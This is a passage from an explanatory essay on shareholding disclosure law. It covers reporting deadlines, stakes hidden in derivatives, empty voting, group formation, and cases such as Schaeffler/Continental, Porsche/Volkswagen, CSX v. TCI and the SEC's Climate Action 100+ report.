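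These figures leave out late filers, who had the most time to keep buying. They also date from when buyers had ten days to file. Buyers have had less time since February 2024 and may respond by buying faster, so the SEC's figures are only a forecast of what the new deadline prevents.

The extra shares matter for control as well as for profit. At 75 percent turnout, a holder with exactly 5 percent of Example Co needs 46.4 percent of the other votes to win a contested election. A holder with the median activist's 6.3 percent needs 45.4 percent, and one with 21.2 percent needs 30.3 percent. The window therefore does little for the typical activist's chances in an election, but a fast buyer with enough money could end it close to working control.

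Bebchuk and colleagues were responding to the law firm Wachtell Lipton, which petitioned the SEC in 2011 to cut the deadline to one day. The firm argued that computerised trading had made the old window obsolete because investors could now buy huge numbers of shares in seconds. If so, stakes at filing should have grown, but the median stayed roughly level from 1994 to 2007, and a regression on 1,398 filings showed no trend after controlling for company size, liquidity and other factors. Later figures are harder to compare. The median for activists in June 2011 was 9 percent, based on only 20 filings. In 2022, the median for 60 filings by prominent activists was 6.6 percent, according to the SEC's analysis.

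### Reports that come late

A shorter deadline would not by itself stop buyers from reporting late. In the hedge fund sample, 193 reports, just over 10 percent, arrived more than ten business days after the buyer crossed the threshold. The law at the time counted calendar days, and more than 20 percent of reports missed that deadline, though this figure makes no allowance for weekends and holidays. Bebchuk and colleagues thought the SEC should enforce the existing deadline before it considered a shorter one.

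The SEC estimated that about 29 percent of first Schedule 13Ds in 2022 were late, but most of the late filers were probably not building a stake in secret. In the decade to 2021, about four fifths of first filings listed no series of market purchases, and most of these came from people who had received their shares through mergers, stock market flotations, pay awards and the like. About 34 percent of that group filed late, compared with 11 percent of those who had bought on the market.

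### Who finds out early

Other investors sometimes seem to know about a stake before the public does. In *Shining a Light in a Dark Corner*, Flugum, Lee and Souther (2023) looked for these investors in the logs of EDGAR, the SEC's public database of company filings. The logs record the internet addresses of people who download documents. They studied 1,286 activist campaigns between 2005 and June 2017. They flagged an investment firm if it looked up a target's reports after the activist had crossed 5 percent but before the activist filed, had shown no interest in that company for the previous 50 days, and had done the same in at least one other campaign by the same activist.

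They found such firms in 90 campaigns, or 7 percent. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because a flagged firm had only about a 0.1 percent chance of looking up another activist's target during the same window. The flagged firms were also more likely than other institutions to increase their holdings in the target. Daily trading in these targets was higher than in other campaigns by 0.3 to 0.5 percent of all shares, which would be 300,000 to 500,000 shares a day at Example Co. These campaigns were more likely to reach a proxy contest, and activists who fought one were more likely to get what they wanted.

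An activist has a reason to tip off such firms, because they make money when the price rises and may later vote for its candidates. The activist also loses little, because its own buying slowed sharply after the downloads and less than 6 percent of its final position was exposed to any price increase the news might cause. But Flugum and colleagues could not establish who passed on the information, and some of the firms may have worked it out for themselves. The method probably misses many informed investors, since it detects only those who used EDGAR from an address registered to an investment firm. Yu Ting Forester Wong's 2020 study, *Wolves at the Door*, is among several that use other signs of a coalition, such as abnormal trading before the report, and find that activists joined by other investors are more likely to succeed. Whether the law counts such investors as one holder depends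 on what they agreed.

The target's executives may also know that an investor is buying before the investor reports it. Zeng (2020), in *Do Managers Exploit Private Information about Their Firm's Investor Base?*, studied 2,087 Schedule 13Ds from 2002 to 2016 and compared insiders' trades before each filing with their trades in the same company at random times some months earlier or later. Insiders bought 63 percent more shares than usual in the five days before the investor crossed 5 percent, and 147 percent more between the crossing and the report. At the 242 companies where they bought before the report, they spent an average of about $191,000 and made about $49,000.

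Companies can hire stock-surveillance firms to track their shareholders. These firms get a daily list of how many shares each custodian bank holds, which is available only with the company's consent, and combine it with what they know about which investors use which banks. In a 2007 survey that Zeng cites, more than half of companies used such a service. Some activists also approach the company themselves. In a 2015 survey, about half of investor-relations officers said they first learned of an activist when it contacted them, and only a fifth said they learned from an SEC filing.

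Insiders bought more in the five days after an activist's large trades than in the five days before. That timing fits insiders reacting to the purchases. Simply agreeing with the activist that the shares were cheap would not explain it. Zeng could not observe what the insiders knew, however, and they may have seen only that somebody was buying heavily, not who it was.

If Zeng is right, secrecy works best against small shareholders, who cannot get the custodian list or expect a call from the activist, and worst against the people with the most power to resist the buyer. Small shareholders cannot rely on market data for a warning either. In a 2015 study of the daily trades listed in Schedule 13Ds, Pierre Collin-Dufresne and Vyacheslav Fos found that activists tended to buy when shares were unusually easy to trade. Standard measures of informed trading were lower on those days, so a shareholder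 who checked them before selling would have been falsely reassured.

### What the sellers give up

Suppose an activist buys 7 million shares of Example Co at $100 each, the last 2 million after its stake has passed 5 percent. When it files its report, the price rises 6 percent to $106. The people who sold those last 2 million shares would have been $12 million better off if they had known about the stake and waited.

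Studies often estimate the price effect of an activist's arrival at about 6 percent, but that figure covers several weeks. The table shows average returns, adjusted for movements in the wider market.

| Study | Period | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| Bebchuk and colleagues | 20 days before the crossing to 20 days after it | About 6% |
| Zeng | 10 days before the report to 10 days after it | About 6% |
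| Zeng | From the crossing to the report | 2.9% |
| Zeng | Day of the report and the next five days | 2.7% |
| Flugum and colleagues | One day before the report to one day after it | 3.2% |

About half of the increase comes before the report is public, so people who sell late in the window receive some of it. If the price jumped 3 percent on disclosure, the loss at Example Co would be about $6 million. Returns also vary widely. In the campaigns that Flugum and colleagues studied, the median three-day return was 2.3 percent, and in at least a quarter of them the share price did worse than the market.

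A deadline affects only the shares an activist buys after crossing the threshold. At Example Co, the activist gains $30 million on its first 5 million shares from the 6 percent rise, and it would keep that gain even if it had to report as soon as it crossed the threshold. The median activist in the hedge fund sample bought at least four fifths of its stake before it had any duty to report. For most buyers, then, the threshold matters far more than the deadline.

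The sellers lost $12 million if the activist would otherwise have told them first and still bought their shares. But if an earlier report would have made the campaign unprofitable, the activist might never have bought in, and the sellers would have sold to someone else for about $100 or less.

### Does secrecy pay for better management?

Lucian Bebchuk and Robert Jackson argued in 2012 that hidden purchases give activists a financial reason to do useful work. An activist who forces a badly run company to improve bears the whole cost of the campaign but shares the benefit with every other shareholder. The activist recovers that cost by buying shares before the price rises. The 2013 study adds that earlier disclosure would harm shareholders because fewer activists would appear and managers everywhere would have less reason to fear one.

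At Example Co, the activist makes $42 million, before the cost of the campaign, if it can buy all 7 million shares at $100. If it must report as soon as it crosses 5 percent, it makes $30 million, because any shares it buys afterwards cost $106. A campaign that costs between $30 million and $42 million would therefore make money in the first case and lose money in the second.

| Cost of the campaign | Profit with 7 million shares bought in secret | Profit if it must report at 5% |
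|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $22 million | $10 million |
| $35 million | $7 million | A loss of $5 million |
| $50 million | A loss of $8 million | A loss of $20 million |

If the campaign costs $20 million, the activist goes ahead with or without secrecy, and secrecy only moves $12 million from the sellers to the activist. If it costs $50 million, the activist stays away in both cases. Secrecy determines whether the campaign happens only when the cost is between $30 million and $42 million. In that range, secrecy gains the other shareholders $558 million on their 93 million shares, provided the higher price reflects a real improvement.

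*Blockholder Disclosure Thresholds and Hedge Fund Activism* (Ordóñez-Calafí and Bernhardt, 2020) summarises a petition in which Wachtell Lipton objected that activists can secretly gather enough stock to force fundamental changes in a company they will own only briefly, and that this damages investors' confidence in the market. The petition's supporters added that earlier reports would get sellers a better price. On brief ownership, Zeng found no reversal of the price increase over the following six months. An earlier study she cites put the median time from an activist hedge fund's first report to its exit at 369 days, which is short compared with the life of a factory but long enough for a quick price spike to fade.

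Both sides had stated their views before the data were available. Bebchuk and his three co-authors had written to the SEC to question the petition, which they complained rested on a handful of anecdotes. Four Wachtell partners replied that waiting for the evidence would mean an "endless and ultimately inconclusive academic debate".

They also disagreed about the board. The petitioners wanted directors to have more time to respond, which an earlier report would give them. Bebchuk and colleagues feared that directors would use that time to adopt a poison pill and stop the buyer at a low stake, so that the other shareholders could not sell to the buyer at a higher price. They proposed applying any shorter deadline only to companies whose charters ruled out such pills. The 2023 amendments include no such condition, although their deadline is much longer than the one day proposed in the petition.

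Ordóñez-Calafí and Bernhardt built a mathematical model of who gains from a lower disclosure threshold. Small investors first put money into a company. Its manager can then choose a bad plan that benefits the manager at their expense, and an activist investor can pay a fixed cost to replace it with a good one. The activist earns that cost back by buying shares from investors who suddenly need cash. A larger order brings it more profit but is more likely to push up the price it pays. The threshold limits how many shares it can buy before it has to disclose its stake.

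Small investors in the model want a low threshold if activists would intervene anyway, since it reduces what they lose by selling too cheaply, but a high one if smaller profits would keep activists away. Their preference therefore depends on how strongly activists respond to profit, which corresponds to the number of campaigns in the $30 million to $42 million range at Example Co. The model does not include an estimate of that number, so we cannot use it to determine whether 5 percent is too high or too low.

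Activists can also prefer a threshold. When managers are very afraid of activists, few misbehave, which leaves activists little to correct. A threshold limits activists' profits, which weakens the threat. More managers then choose the bad plan, and activists have more to correct. Whenever activists want a threshold for this reason, small investors would rather have none.

The $12 million at Example Co passes from one investor to another, so it matters to society as a whole only through its effects on behaviour. If small investors expect to lose too much to activists, they invest less in companies, and a lower threshold can then make society better off even though it discourages some useful campaigns. The best threshold for society lies between the one small investors want and the one activists want, unless both groups would prefer no threshold at all.

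The SEC's figures suggest that the shorter deadline adopted in 2023 shifts too little money to help sellers much or to deter many activists. If the activist at Example Co still had a tenth of its 7 million shares to buy at the new deadline, a 6 percent price rise would add $4.2 million to their cost, and 97 percent of the filers in the SEC's sample had no more than a tenth left to buy. Commissioner Hester Peirce, the only member of the SEC to vote against the amendments, nevertheless said that they rested on "flawed economics", according to Thomson Reuters' *Commissioner Peirce Criticizes SEC Adoption of Revised Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*.

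The model leaves out one kind of buyer that the Williams Act was meant to expose. The activist in the model makes money only when the share price rises and always replaces a bad plan with a good one. But someone who buys shares in Example Co to control it might sell its assets cheaply to another company they own. Such a buyer could profit while the share price fell, and the other shareholders would have no reason to want the buyer's share purchases kept secret.

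## Stakes hidden in derivatives and borrowed shares

The Williams Act counts shares by the power to vote or sell them, but an investor can have the votes without the gains and losses, or the gains and losses without the votes. *The New Vote Buying* (Hu and Black, 2006) calls the first arrangement "empty voting", which means having many more votes than economic exposure to the share price. It calls the second "hidden ownership" when the disclosure rules do not cover the economic exposure but would if the investor held the shares directly. Hidden ownership is "morphable" if the investor can probably also get the votes when it wants them.

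### A swap, step by step

Suppose an investor owns 4.9 million shares of Example Co, or 4.9 percent, and wants 10 million more without filing a report. It signs a cash-settled equity swap with a bank. The bank agrees to pay the investor the dividends on 10 million shares and any rise in their value, and the investor agrees to pay the bank a fee and any fall in their value.

1. The share price is $100. The bank does not want to bet on Example Co, so it buys 10 million shares for $1 billion as a hedge.
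2. The price rises to $110. The bank owes the investor $100 million, but its shares have gained $100 million, so it breaks even and keeps the fee.
3. The investor ends the swap and collects the $100 million. The bank no longer needs its shares, and selling them all on the exchange would push the price down.
4. The investor offers to take them at $110, which costs $1.1 billion. After the $100 million from the swap, it has paid $1 billion, as if it had bought the shares at the start.

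The investor now has 14.9 percent of the votes, but until the last step it had only 4.9 percent and did not have to report. If it splits the swap between three banks, each needs to buy only 3.3 percent, so none passes the threshold either. A bank that doesn't vote its shares still helps the investor, because it bought them from people who might have voted the other way.

The contract cannot promise the investor the shares, because such a promise would usually count as ownership, so the investor relies on the bank's interest in selling. *Hedge Funds, Insiders, and the Decoupling of Economic and Voting Ownership* (Hu and Black, 2007) describes how this worked for Perry, an American hedge fund with a large stake in the New Zealand company Rubicon. In 2001 Perry sold 31 million shares to two banks, took out swaps on the same number and reported that it no longer held 5 percent. In July 2002,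 just before a shareholders' meeting, it ended the swaps, bought the shares back and disclosed a 16 percent stake. New Zealand's Court of Appeal thought it almost certain that the banks would sell to Perry if they still had the shares, but upheld Perry's decision not to report.

Banks do not always hand over the shares behind a client's swaps. In 2006 the hedge fund Pershing Square wanted to vote against a buyout of Sears Canada's minority shareholders but could not get the shares from the bank that held them, which had taken a job managing the offer for the bidder.

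### Votes without the risk

The simplest way to get votes without exposure to the share price is to borrow shares. The borrower can vote them but must return them on request and pass on any dividends, so the lender keeps the gains and losses. A loan of a few days is enough, because the borrower needs the shares only around the record date. At an annual fee of 0.5 percent, borrowing $800 million worth of Example Co stock (8 million shares) for five days would cost about $55,000. An American borrower with more than 5 percent of the votes has to report them, but the deadline may fall after the record date. Federal Reserve rules also bar lending shares for voting in many circumstances.

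The table shows who has what in each arrangement, before fees.

| Position in 10 million shares | Votes | Result if the price rises by $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shareholder | 10 million | Gains $100 million |
| Investor with a cash-settled swap | None | Gains $100 million |
| Bank that holds the shares as a hedge | 10 million | Breaks even |
| Borrower who keeps the shares | 10 million | Breaks even |
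| Lender of the shares | None | Gains $100 million |
| Borrower who sells the shares (a short seller) | None | Loses $100 million |

In 2002 the hedge fund Laxey Partners owned about 1 percent of the property company British Land. It borrowed another 8 percent just before the record date and used more than 9 percent of the votes to support a proposal to break up the company. Hu and Black point out that borrowing like this can help shareholders who are too scattered to challenge managers, though they take no view on whether Laxey's plan was good.

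An empty voter can also profit from harming the company. In 2004 Perry owned 7 million shares of King Pharmaceuticals, which Mylan Laboratories had agreed to buy. Perry bought 9.9 percent of Mylan to help the deal pass and hedged all its exposure to Mylan's share price. It would have gained if Mylan overpaid for King, at the expense of Mylan's other shareholders. Mylan abandoned the purchase before the vote. In Hong Kong in 2006, a fund apparently borrowed shares of Henderson Investment, voted them against a buyout that the market expected to succeed, and sold the shares short before the result was known. The buyout failed and the shares fell 17 percent.

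Managers can use the same methods to protect themselves. A company cannot vote its own shares, but it can lend them to someone who will. *Equity and Debt Decoupling and Empty Voting II* (Hu and Black, 2008) mentions a Hungarian firm that bought back 40 percent of its stock during a takeover fight and lent it to friendly banks, which could vote the shares. Hu and Black's list of known or rumoured cases grew from 21 in 2006 to more than 80 by 2008, in over 20 countries. Nobody knows how many other cases stayed secret, or how much of the growth came from more thorough searching.

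### Schaeffler and Continental

In July 2008 Schaeffler, a family-owned German maker of bearings, announced a bid for Continental, a much better-known supplier of tyres and car parts. Schaeffler disclosed at the same time that it already had access to about 36 percent of Continental's shares. It had not reported any of this stake, which came in three parts:

| Form | Stake in Continental | German reporting threshold |
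|---|---|---|
| Shares | 2.97% | 3% |
| Rights to acquire shares | 4.95% | 5% |
| Cash-settled swaps | About 28% | None |

German law did not yet require investors to add the first two parts together. In *Meldepflichten bei Veränderung von Beteiligungsverhältnissen* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2008), a reply to a parliamentary question, the government explained that the rule for derivatives covered only those that gave the holder a legal right to shares, which cash-settled swaps did not. According to press reports cited by the questioners, Schaeffler had spread its swaps over several banks, in packages of under 3 percent each. Other investors could therefore see none of the 36 percent.

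The swaps made the public offer easier to win. Schaeffler could end them at any time, and if it did so while the offer was open, the banks could accept the offer and sell Schaeffler the shares they held as hedges.

Continental (2008) called the swaps illegal and cited legal experts who agreed, but the German regulator, BaFin, found no breach. Zetzsche (2009), in *Hidden Ownership in Europe*, argued that BaFin was wrong because European rules already covered shares that someone else held on an investor's behalf. He also thought weak enforcement helped explain why Schaeffler took the risk. Government figures support his view that enforcement was weak. BaFin found 622 breaches of the duty to report shareholdings between January 2007 and July 2008 and had imposed fines for 32 of them, averaging about €4,700.

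A pending law, the Risk Limitation Act, would make investors add their shares and options together. The government calculated that under this law the public would have heard of Schaeffler's stake by 11 July at the latest, four days before Schaeffler announced its bid. But the disclosure would have shown less than 8 percent, because the law still left out cash-settled swaps. The government had judged that the extra information would not justify the paperwork. It then promised a review, and since February 2012 German law has required investors to report cash-settled positions too.

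Continental's board was still able to bargain. Under terms the two companies agreed in August 2008, published by PresseBox, Schaeffler raised its price from €69.37 to €75 a share and promised to hold no more than 49.99 percent for four years. Shareholders who had sold to the banks before the announcement did not get the higher price.

### Porsche and Volkswagen

Two months later, the same gap in German law contributed to a highly unusual movement in Volkswagen's share price. Porsche had been buying Volkswagen shares for years and had disclosed a 35.14 percent stake in September 2008. On Sunday 26 October, Porsche SE's *Porsche heads for domination agreement* (2008) reported a stake of 42.6 percent and revealed cash-settled options on another 31.5 percent.

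Porsche's options, which it had bought from Maple Bank, fixed the price at which it could buy more Volkswagen shares. If an option had a set price of €200 and the share rose to €300, Maple would pay Porsche €100. Porsche could put that towards a share, leaving it €200 to pay. *Market Efficiency and Limits to Arbitrage* (Allen, Haas and colleagues, 2020) describes how Maple hedged with derivatives from other banks, which in turn hedged by holding Volkswagen shares. Each bank stayed below the reporting threshold, so nobody outside could see how many shares were locked up.

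The German state of Lower Saxony held another 20.1 percent and was not selling. Before the announcement, an investor who subtracted the known stakes would have expected a large supply of shares to remain:

100 − 35.1 − 20.1 = 44.8 percent.

With Porsche's new figures, the calculation became

100 − 42.6 − 31.5 − 20.1 = 5.8 percent.

Without the options, the figure would still have been 37.3 percent. The 5.8 percent figure was right only if the banks had hedged all of the options with shares and would keep those shares, but traders had little time to check this.

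Many hedge funds had borrowed Volkswagen shares and sold them, expecting the price to fall, and they had to buy shares to return to the lenders. One group of funds said in a lawsuit that its short positions alone exceeded 13 percent of Volkswagen's shares, over twice the apparent supply, according to Hedge Fund Law Report's *Hedge Fund Holders of Short Positions in Volkswagen Sue Porsche*. *German regulator investigates Volkswagen shares manipulation* reports that the price rose from €210.52 on the Friday to €1,005.01 on the Tuesday. Volkswagen briefly became the most valuable listed company in the world.

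Allen and colleagues estimate that short sellers lost more than €20 billion. They argue that Porsche engineered the squeeze to escape insolvency and made at least €6 billion from it. In its first announcement, Porsche said it was disclosing its position so that short sellers could close theirs calmly. In *Short Sellers Responsible for Extreme Price Movements in Volkswagen Ordinary Shares* (2008), Porsche SE denied any manipulation and offered to settle options on up to 5 percent of the shares, which could nearly have doubled the supply. Prosecutors charged two Porsche executives but did not win a conviction for market manipulation.

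Whatever Porsche intended, traders could not have misjudged the supply of shares so badly if it had reported the options as it acquired them, as the 2012 reform would have required. Hidden stakes can also hurt people who don't care who controls the company. The short sellers in Volkswagen were betting on the share price, and they needed to know the size of Porsche's position to judge how many shares they could buy back.

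### LVMH and Hermès

In October 2010 the luxury group LVMH surprised its rival Hermès by announcing that it had become a large shareholder. Reuters' *LVMH fined 8 million euros over Hermes stake-building* gives the stake as 14 percent, while RetailDetail's *8 million euro fine for LVMH in Hermès affair* (2013) gives 17 percent, which includes derivatives that LVMH was still converting into shares. LVMH acquired about 10 percent of Hermès that month, according to the company statement reproduced in BroadwayWorld's *LVMH Ends AMF Proceedings* (2013). It had previously held its exposure to those shares through swaps with several banks, and French law at the time did not count cash-settled swaps towards the 5 percent disclosure threshold.

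The French regulator, the AMF, therefore had to find another basis for punishing LVMH. AFP's *LVMH fined 8 million euros over Hermes stake* reports that the AMF accepted that no single deal broke the disclosure rules, but saw no commercial reason for the way LVMH had structured the deals. It held that LVMH should have informed the market in its accounts for 2008 and 2009, and again in June 2010. LVMH's *Hermès*, a statement on the end of the case, says the AMF believed that LVMH had by then agreed with two of its three banks to take the shares. LVMH emphasised that the regulator had found no breach of the threshold rules.

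In June 2013 the AMF fined LVMH €8 million, a record for the AMF and close to the legal maximum of €10 million. But LVMH kept its shares and had bought more. FashionNetwork's *LVMH will not appeal AMF fine over Hermes* puts its stake that year at 23.1 percent. Under a change to France's threshold rule that took effect in October 2012, investors there must count cash-settled positions as if they were shares.

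### Should exposure count as ownership?

Britain had acted earlier. In 2005 its Takeover Panel, which supervises bids, found that investors with swaps often expected the bank to vote as they wished or sell them the shares, so it began requiring investors to disclose their economic exposure during bids. In 2009 the financial regulator extended the requirement to periods without a bid, with a threshold of 3 percent. A 2013 European Union directive requires all member states to count derivatives with an economic effect similar to owning shares toward disclosure thresholds, whether or not they settle in cash.

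In the United States, the change that the SEC proposed in 2022 and dropped in 2023 was narrower. It would have counted cash-settled derivatives only if the holder wanted to influence control, and it left out swaps on a single company's shares, for which the SEC had issued guidance in 2011 and proposed a separate reporting rule. The guidance that the SEC published in place of the change resembles that of 2011. As the law firm Barnes & Thornburg explains, a holder may count as the owner in three situations:

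- the derivative gives it power over how someone votes or sells the shares, through the contract or otherwise;
- it acquired the derivative as part of a plan to evade the reporting rules;
- it has a right to acquire the shares within 60 days, or at any time if it wants to influence control.

The SEC's main reason was that cash-settled derivatives usually give their holders only an economic interest. According to Shearman & Sterling, another law firm, the SEC also said that a bank does not form a group with its client merely by buying shares as a hedge, provided it does so on its own initiative. A good argument for this approach is that most people who bet on a share price have no wish to run the company. Also, if the bank and its client both report the same 10 million shares, a careless reader will count them twice.

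An advantage of the European approach is that nobody needs to prove what the bank and its client expected of each other. Perry's swaps gave it no enforceable right to its Rubicon shares, but it got them back anyway. American courts can look for a plan to evade the rules, as one did in *CSX v. TCI* (2008), but this requires evidence about motives. The reporting also seems manageable, since Hu and Black found that British filers coped well, and 14 of London's largest hedge funds asked European regulators for such a rule in 2007.

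Example Co's investor, with 4.9 percent in shares and 10 percent in swaps, would have to report 14.9 percent under the British rule and might report nothing under the American one. If it bought another 200,000 shares, it would pass 5 percent and have to file a Schedule 13D. Since 2023 that form has explicitly required a description of cash-settled derivatives, so the $20 million purchase would require the investor to disclose its $1 billion swap position.

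Investors use swaps for other reasons too, such as borrowing cheaply or saving tax, so disclosure rules do not explain every hidden stake. But Schaeffler stopped 0.03 percentage points short of one threshold and 0.05 short of another, and held the rest in a form to which no threshold applied. Another hedge fund, Atticus, told the *Wall Street Journal* that it routinely used derivatives to avoid disclosure. When a rule counts one form of influence, people who want to hide their influence have a reason to switch to a form it does not count. A reporting rule for AI that counted only formally delegated decisions would leave a similar gap, because an institution could have a person sign every decision and still adopt whatever the AI system recommended.

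## When separate holders count as one

Investors can also hide a large stake by dividing it among allies. If four hedge funds each buy 4 percent of Example Co, none of them has to file a report, yet together they hold 16 percent. At 75 percent turnout, one fund acting alone needs 47.2 percent of the other votes cast to win a contested election, while the four together need 36.4 percent. The law therefore adds up the stakes of holders who coordinate. American law calls such holders a group, and takeover codes elsewhere describe them as acting in concert. Before the stakes can be added, someone has to show that the funds are working together, and the funds have good reason not to leave a record of it.

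### What counts as an agreement

National Law Review's *SEC Staff Eases Section 13(d) Group Formation Concerns* explains that, under the American test, two or more investors form a group when they agree to act together to acquire, hold, vote or dispose of a company's shares. If their combined stake passes 10 percent, each member may have to report and to give the company any profit it makes by buying and selling the shares within six months.

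The agreement can be unwritten and even unspoken, so courts infer it from what investors say to each other and when they trade. The SEC (2017) publishes its staff's answers to common questions about the rules and last added to them in November 2026. Shareholders form a group if they promise to vote for one another's board candidates, or if several large holders jointly hire an adviser to talk management out of a share offering. Investors who negotiate together to buy new shares from a company are not a group for that reason alone, as long as each decides for itself whether to buy and has no obligation to the others about how it will hold, vote or sell its shares.

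The staff gave that last answer after *Augenbaum v. Anson*, a lawsuit about several funds that bought notes and shares from Genius Brands in 2020 and quickly sold shares at a profit. Another shareholder claimed that the funds had been a group holding more than 10 percent of the stock and therefore owed their profits to the company. In 2023 the court dismissed the claim, finding that identical contracts and a shared lead investor did not suggest an agreement. A year later a different judge let an amended version proceed, finding that the allegations together suggested "a coordinated strategy to acquire and then dispose of Genius stock". In 2025 the court let a jury decide whether the funds had been a group. The jury could consider evidence that the funds knew each other's identities and had exchanged comments on the draft contract. Several funds settled, and the jury found for the two that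 went to trial. The National Law Review points out that it is hard to draw a legal lesson from such a verdict.

Courts ask for more than parallel conduct because investors often behave alike without any contact. Imagine 1,000 pairs of large shareholders, of which 20 have a secret agreement and always vote the same way. The other 980 pairs have no agreement but read the same research, and they vote alike on any given question 90 percent of the time. Over ten votes, about 35 percent of these innocent pairs (0.9¹⁰) will agree every time. A regulator who looked for perfect agreement would pick out 362 pairs, and only 20 of them, or about one in 18, would have agreed on anything. (Copies of one AI model pose the same difficulty, since they can give the same answer without communicating.)

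### CSX v. TCI

The best-known American case on hidden groups concerned CSX, a large railroad. In late 2006 the London hedge fund TCI began building up cash-settled swaps on CSX shares, which at their peak gave it exposure to about 14 percent of the company. Another fund, 3G, started buying shares in February 2007. The two funds did not report that they were a group until December, when they disclosed that they owned a little over 8 percent of CSX's shares. They then nominated five candidates for CSX's twelve-member board, and CSX sued.

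In June 2008, Judge Lewis Kaplan ruled that the funds had formed a group by 13 February 2007, ten months before they reported it. He had no written agreement as evidence, but the heads of the funds already knew each other and had talked about CSX, and 3G's purchases tended to follow those conversations. Kaplan did not think this pattern was a coincidence. He also held that TCI had used the swaps to evade the reporting rules, and therefore counted as the owner of the shares its banks held as hedges.

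CSX gained little from winning in court. Kaplan ordered the funds not to break the rules again but concluded that precedent prevented him from cancelling their votes, because shareholders had received the missing information before the election. Four of the funds' five candidates won board seats.

The appeal court upheld the decision to let the funds vote, but gave its full reasons only in July 2011. Its judges could not agree on whether TCI owned the shares behind its swaps, so they left that question open. They also ruled that Kaplan's findings about the group were too general. A group requires an agreement on what to do with actual shares, and the funds might have coordinated their swaps, or their plans for the company, without one. The court sent the group issue back to Kaplan three years after the election.

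Investors therefore still have no ruling from that court on swaps. In July 2026 the SEC's staff added to its earlier guidance on swaps, citing a letter it had sent to Kaplan during the trial. The staff said that an ordinary cash-settled swap is not in itself evidence of a scheme to evade the rules.

### Wolf packs

TCI and 3G talked to each other, but in a wolf pack, a lead activist and several followers buy into the same company at about the same time without any agreement. The leader may drop a hint before filing its report, or the followers may notice unusual trading and guess who is behind it. If the leader has 6 percent of Example Co and six followers buy 2 percent each, the pack has 18 percent, but the public report shows only the leader's 6 percent. At 75 percent turnout, the leader would need 45.7 percent of the other votes for a majority without the pack's support, and 34.2 percent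 with it.

No follower has to promise anything, because each expects to make money anyway. A follower shares in any price rise that the leader's report brings and pays none of the campaign's costs. It will probably vote for the leader's candidates too, since it bought the shares hoping the campaign would succeed.

John Coffee and Darius Palia described this tactic in *The Wolf at the Door* (2016). They emphasised that a leader can usually tip off its allies legally. Insider trading law mostly punishes people who misuse information they have a duty to keep confidential, and an activist's own plans belong to the activist. A stricter SEC rule prohibits such tips before a tender offer but does not cover ordinary stock-exchange purchases. Coffee and Palia worried that packs push companies to cut long-term investment, and favoured a shorter reporting window to give packs less time to form.

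The law on groups may cover some of these tips. In 2023, the SEC issued guidance instead of a new definition of a group. It warned that an investor may form a group with others if it tells them about its upcoming Schedule 13D filing to get them to buy, and they buy as a result. Showing this still requires proof of the tip and its purpose. Researchers who find suspicious downloads or trades before a filing, as Flugum and colleagues did, usually cannot prove either.

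A pack can form even without a tip. In a theoretical model by Doruk Cetemen and co-authors (2026), a leader and a follower trade in turn, then separately decide how much effort to put into improving the company. An investor with more shares gains more from an improvement, so it is willing to do more of the work. The leader benefits if the follower buys more, and can encourage this because its own trades affect the price the follower sees. One investor can thus influence another through trades alone, leaving no messages for investigators to find. The model does not show how often this happens.

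### When talking to management costs a fund the short form

Many large fund managers hold more than 5 percent of a company and can file the short Schedule 13G only while they do not try to influence control of it. On 11 February 2025, the SEC's staff published new guidance on which discussions with management could make them ineligible to use it.

A fund manager can explain its views and how they may affect its votes and still use the short form. It loses the short form if it calls for the sale of the company or the election of rival directors. It may also lose it if it recommends a lesser change, such as abolishing a staggered board, changing executive pay or adopting a climate policy, and indicates, even implicitly, that it will vote against directors who refuse. A fund could tell Example Co "we generally vote against staggered boards", but it may lose the short form if it says "remove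 yours or we will vote against your chairman".

SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda (2025) said the guidance reiterated long-standing rules. Some investors evidently saw something new in it and cut back their contact with companies while they worked out what it meant. According to Mondaq's *New Schedule 13D And 13G CFIs Aim To Clarify The Impact*, they later adapted by sending agendas in advance and opening meetings with disclaimers. In September 2026 the staff reassured investors that a fund does not lose the short form merely by attending a meeting the company requested, asking about the company's filings, or telling someone collecting proxies how it thinks about an issue.

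### Climate Action 100+ and ExxonMobil

In May 2021 the investment firm Engine No. 1 won three seats on ExxonMobil's board with only 0.02 percent of the stock (Klein and Goldstein 2021, *Engine No. 1 Lessons for Environmental Proxy Campaigns*). It won because much larger shareholders, including BlackRock, voted for its candidates. On 7 October 2026 the SEC published the results of an investigation into whether some of these shareholders had secretly formed a group.

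The investigation centred on Climate Action 100+, an initiative through which investors press large greenhouse gas emitters to change their policies. Legal 500's *SEC Issues Section 21(a) Report On Investor Coalitions, "Group" Formation* (2026) gives the SEC's account. CalPERS, California's pension fund for public employees, founded the initiative in 2017, and Ceres, a Boston nonprofit, supports it in North America. The initiative appointed lead investors for each company and "flagged" the shareholder proposals it wanted members to support.

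In 2019 SEC staff allowed ExxonMobil to leave a proposal on emissions off its ballot. The lead investors responded by campaigning for votes against its entire board. Later that year, according to the report, several members made an 18-month plan to end in a "board refresh", with an outside activist running a proxy contest in 2021. One lead investor introduced Ceres to a fund manager who later joined Engine No. 1. BlackRock and State Street, two of the largest asset managers, had hesitated to join the initiative, partly because acting alongside other investors might get them into trouble with regulators, but both joined in 2020.

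Much of the report concerns pressure on such managers to join and to vote with the others, through critical publicity, phone calls, meetings and coordinated complaints from their clients. This pressure matters to the SEC's legal argument. A list of flagged votes is weak evidence of an agreement by itself, because members can ignore it without consequence. If members who ignore it can expect bad press and calls from angry clients, the list starts to work like an agreement. The SEC concluded that flagging combined with such pressure may be evidence of an implied agreement, even if the members never communicate directly.

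Members had publicly said that they made their own voting decisions. Mayer Brown's *SEC Investigative Report Addresses Possible Schedule 13D Reporting Obligations* (2026) explains that, in the SEC's view, such a disclaimer does not prevent a group from forming if other evidence shows an agreement. Membership could also endanger a fund's short-form status if the organisation aims to replace directors at a particular company and the fund acts to support that aim. The SEC added that investors who fund an activist through an intermediary to hide their part in a campaign may be evading the reporting rules.

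The SEC nevertheless took no enforcement action. It expressed "serious concerns" but found no evidence that BlackRock or State Street had agreed how to vote or had told others in the initiative how they would vote. The document is a Section 21(a) report, the SEC's first in eight years. It sets out the SEC's view of the law, which no court has tested, without finding that anyone broke the law.

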